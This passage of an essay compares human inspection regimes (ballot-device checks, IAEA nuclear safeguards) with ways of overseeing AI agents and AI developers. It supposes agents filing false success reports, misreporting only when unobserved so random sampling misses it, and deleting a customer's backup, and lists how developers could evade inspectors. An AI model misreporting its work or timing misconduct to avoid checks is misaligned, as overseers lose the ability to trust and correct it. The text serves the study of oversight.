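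Few complaints reach officials when so few people check. Bernhard and colleagues calculate the smallest share of voters who would report a problem if an attacker changed just enough ballots to reverse the result:

a = m × d / (2(1 − d))

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of altered ballots that voters notice and correct. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point. If voters notice 6.6% of the changes, fewer than one voter in 5,000 complains, and officials would probably attribute the complaints to confusion. If they notice 86%, one in 67 complains. Even then, a voter can't prove that the machine printed the wrong name, because only she saw what she pressed. Five of the participants who noticed the change thought the mistake might have been their own.

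Election experts disagree about how to respond. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that most people mark their ballots by hand. Wallach (2019) argues in *On the security of ballot marking devices* that officials can gain confidence in the devices through reasonable auditing procedures and so keep the devices' advantages for disabled voters. Critics of the devices also think it is unfair to make voters responsible for detecting an attack on the whole system.

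If the head of operations just tells the sales clerks to look at the restored table, she is doing about as much as the sign above the scanner. She would do better to give each clerk a printed list of orders from before the failure and ask them to tick off every one before the table goes back into use.

### How nuclear safeguards fit together

Unlike voters, who check the machine once, nuclear inspectors have to keep track of material for decades, although they are seldom on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. Each country first declares what material it has and where. The inspectors then take their own measurements and compare them with the country's records, a method called *material accountancy*. Nuclear Engineering International describes this as the basic measure, with the others supporting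 it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a store held 100 kg of uranium at the last visit, and its books show that 20 kg has since arrived and 30 kg has left. The store should now hold 90 kg. If an inspector weighs the uranium and finds only 84 kg, she has found a problem that tidy paperwork can't explain away. If she finds 89.9 kg, the difference may only be measurement error.

Her measurement is valid only for the day she takes it. To avoid repeating it constantly, the agency relies on *containment and surveillance*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) explains that the purpose is to ensure that nothing changes between inspections. An inspector weighs the material, puts it in a container and seals it. At the next visit, she checks the seal instead of weighing everything again. Inspectors call the result *continuity of knowledge*.

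Inspectors also have to check the seals themselves. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, they use each metal seal only once. They photograph a fibre-optic seal's unique pattern when they install it, then compare it with a new photograph at every later visit. Cameras monitor activities that seals can't, such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. At one count, the IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place. An early IAEA article defines surveillance as "instrumental or human observation", so the agency has long counted both cameras and people as means of surveillance.

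Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A seal on a box that nobody has measured protects an unknown quantity, and a measurement without a seal or camera is soon out of date. A camera can show that nobody entered the store, but not how much uranium was there to begin with. Inspectors connect the system to the physical material, and there are few of them. According to the IAEA, about 275 inspectors regularly visit sites, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and they verified some 27,900 seals in 2021.

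A company could treat its orders table in a similar way. On Monday, someone compares the restored table with paper records and stores a hash of the table where neither the agent nor the contractor can change it. If nobody is supposed to edit those old orders, a matching hash on Friday means Monday's check still holds.

### What inspectors missed

Safeguards inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. IAEA (1992) acknowledged after the Gulf War that the areas they visited took up not much more than a quarter of the site. According to the IAEA, Iraq had carried out most of its clandestine work in other buildings there. A British minister told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991). As far as anyone knew, those reports were true, but people took them as evidence about more than the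 inspectors had seen.

When countries negotiated the standard agreement in the early 1970s, they rejected South Africa's proposal to limit safeguards to declared material. Pursuit argues that the agency later drifted towards neglecting undeclared material anyway. South Africa itself went on to build seven nuclear devices and had secretly dismantled them by 1991. It confirmed their existence when it declared them in 1993 (SIPRI, 2023). After Iraq, a new protocol gave inspectors access to more places and more information.

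Iran is a current example of how inspections fail when the owner refuses access. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has not let inspectors back into them. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Western governments complained in November 2026 that the IAEA had had no continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Murphy also reports that the agency had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter.

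Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They never got there, and the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If inspectors return, they can weigh the uranium they find, but that won't tell them where any that is missing went.

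### Fifty-nine checks

An overseer can check an AI agent the way auditors do, by picking reports at random and checking the outcome of each for herself. Suppose the agent files thousands of reports a month and 5% of them are false, which is well below the rates that researchers have found for long reviews and coding work. If she checks 59 reports, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report.

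| Share of reports that are false | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of items an inspector needs to check is 3 divided by the share of false items she wants to rule out. If she checks 59 and finds nothing wrong, she has good evidence that fewer than 5% are false, though some still may be.

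This works only if the agent can't predict which reports she will check. If she always checks weekday jobs because she is at work then, an agent that reports falsely only at weekends will pass every check, whether she makes 59 or 5,900. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training on checked jobs can improve the agent's behaviour on those jobs alone. She should make the reports final before drawing the sample, as the auditors in Merced did. She should also make sure that the agent can't repair a job between the draw and the check.

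The calculation also holds only if she notices every false report she checks. If she noticed only 6.6% of them, the rate for voters who received no prompting, 59 checks would have about an 18% chance of finding one. She would need about 900. She would do much better to spend ten minutes on each of 59 reports, with something to compare them against, than to glance at several hundred.

Sampling is a poor way to catch rare failures when a single one can be disastrous. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup and reports success in one job out of 10,000, an inspector who checks 59 jobs at random has a 0.6% chance of including that job. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 9,500 jobs, and the backup would already be gone. Election audits avoid this problem because one misread ballot rarely matters, and auditors only need to know that the errors are too few to change the winner.

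To guard against jobs like this, she has to know in advance which jobs could do serious harm. She can then check all of them or, better, prevent the agent from deleting backups at all. Lindeman and Stark likewise allow auditors to supplement the random sample with ballots chosen for a particular reason. Choosing what to check in this way can't account for kinds of disaster that nobody has thought of.

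### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers for AI

Several proposals would apply the methods of nuclear inspectors to companies and countries that develop advanced AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an international team could visit developers to check that they are running authorised code and carrying out the required safety tests. It also lists ways to evade the team, such as hiding the code or finishing the work at an organisation not registered as an AI developer. In the second case, as at Tuwaitha, the secret work would go on somewhere the inspectors have no reason to visit.

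*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes challenge inspections. If there is credible information about dangerous AI work at a site, the country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This should work well for hardware, because nobody can empty a large data centre overnight without being seen. It works less well for software, because a developer could delete files or send a copy of the model abroad over the network before the inspectors arrived.

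An inspector in a data centre would see some things and not others.

| | What she can observe | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Their location and size | Whether there are others elsewhere |
| Power | How much electricity the site draws | What the computers use it for |
| Chips | How many there are, and of what type | What they ran last week |
| Seals | Whether anyone has opened a sealed cabinet | What the machines inside it computed |
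| People | Who works there and what they tell her | What they are hiding, or were never told |

Server racks sound the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. If an inspector asks to see what they are doing, an engineer will show her a screen, which is another record from the owner's software. To verify the computation, she needs something closer to repeating it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions re-running part of a model's training to check that the developer followed an agreed specification for the model's behaviour. A person would still have to confirm that the developer can't control the machine doing the re-run.

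Staff know things that visitors cannot see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviewing them on neutral ground with guarantees for their safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. It rates both as highly feasible within a year, but estimates one to four years for AI tools that inspect secret data and reveal only a verdict. The draft agreement on superintelligence would void any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation.

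*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests helping potential whistleblowers by letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors. An engineer may not know anything is wrong until she reads that her team's computers sat idle in March, when she knows they were running. Interviews, by contrast, depend on people giving something away by accident, and according to the paper they would be more robust if lie detection were more reliable. An engineer may also sincerely tell an inspector something false, such as that a training run was for a medical project, because her employer told her so.

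The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what standards to audit them against.

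Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November for legislation that would go further. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. An evaluator who is there every day would be harder to mislead with a staged display. She could attend a meeting, notice that a safety test had been dropped from the schedule and ask the person who last ran it why. She would still need independent logs to know what the models had done.

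### Cost, speed, capture and access

Human observers are expensive, but good records reduce how much they have to check. In a California example, Stark (2023) calculates that auditors would need to examine about 70 ballot cards if they compared cards individually, but 26,700 if they compared whole batches. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 cards, and he estimates that his method would have needed about 1,300. A company can save its overseer work in the same way by keeping a separate record of each job an agent does, rather than a monthly total.

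Speed is a harder problem. An agent can finish a thousand jobs before an inspector arrives. Sampling the jobs afterwards and sealing the evidence help her find out what happened, but neither prevents it. Amodei proposes slowing the process at the points that matter most, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That would give evaluators time to look, but it would not help a company whose agent is already at work, for example restoring a database.

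Inspectors can also come to serve the people they inspect. An auditor hired and paid by a company has a reason to keep it happy, and an evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers may come to see things their way. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, an international body would work with member countries to maintain lists of approved inspectors, so a developer could not simply pick its own. Using public dice to select what is examined, with several parties contributing to the seed, at least prevents a friendly auditor from making that choice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. He has a point that a leading company should not write the rules for its rivals, but that is a separate worry about who designs the inspections, and it has little bearing on whether inspectors would find anything.

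Companies will object that inspectors could leak their secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would limit interviews to a narrow set of questions agreed in advance. This protects secrets but also tells the developer what inspectors will not ask. Some developers and governments may refuse access entirely, as Iran has. The proposal therefore relies on intelligence agencies, which can sometimes learn things without the owner's cooperation, but weaker countries would have to trust what stronger ones told them. If an agreement sets a deadline for access, a refusal is also a breach that everyone can see, so other countries can respond without first proving what is inside the building.
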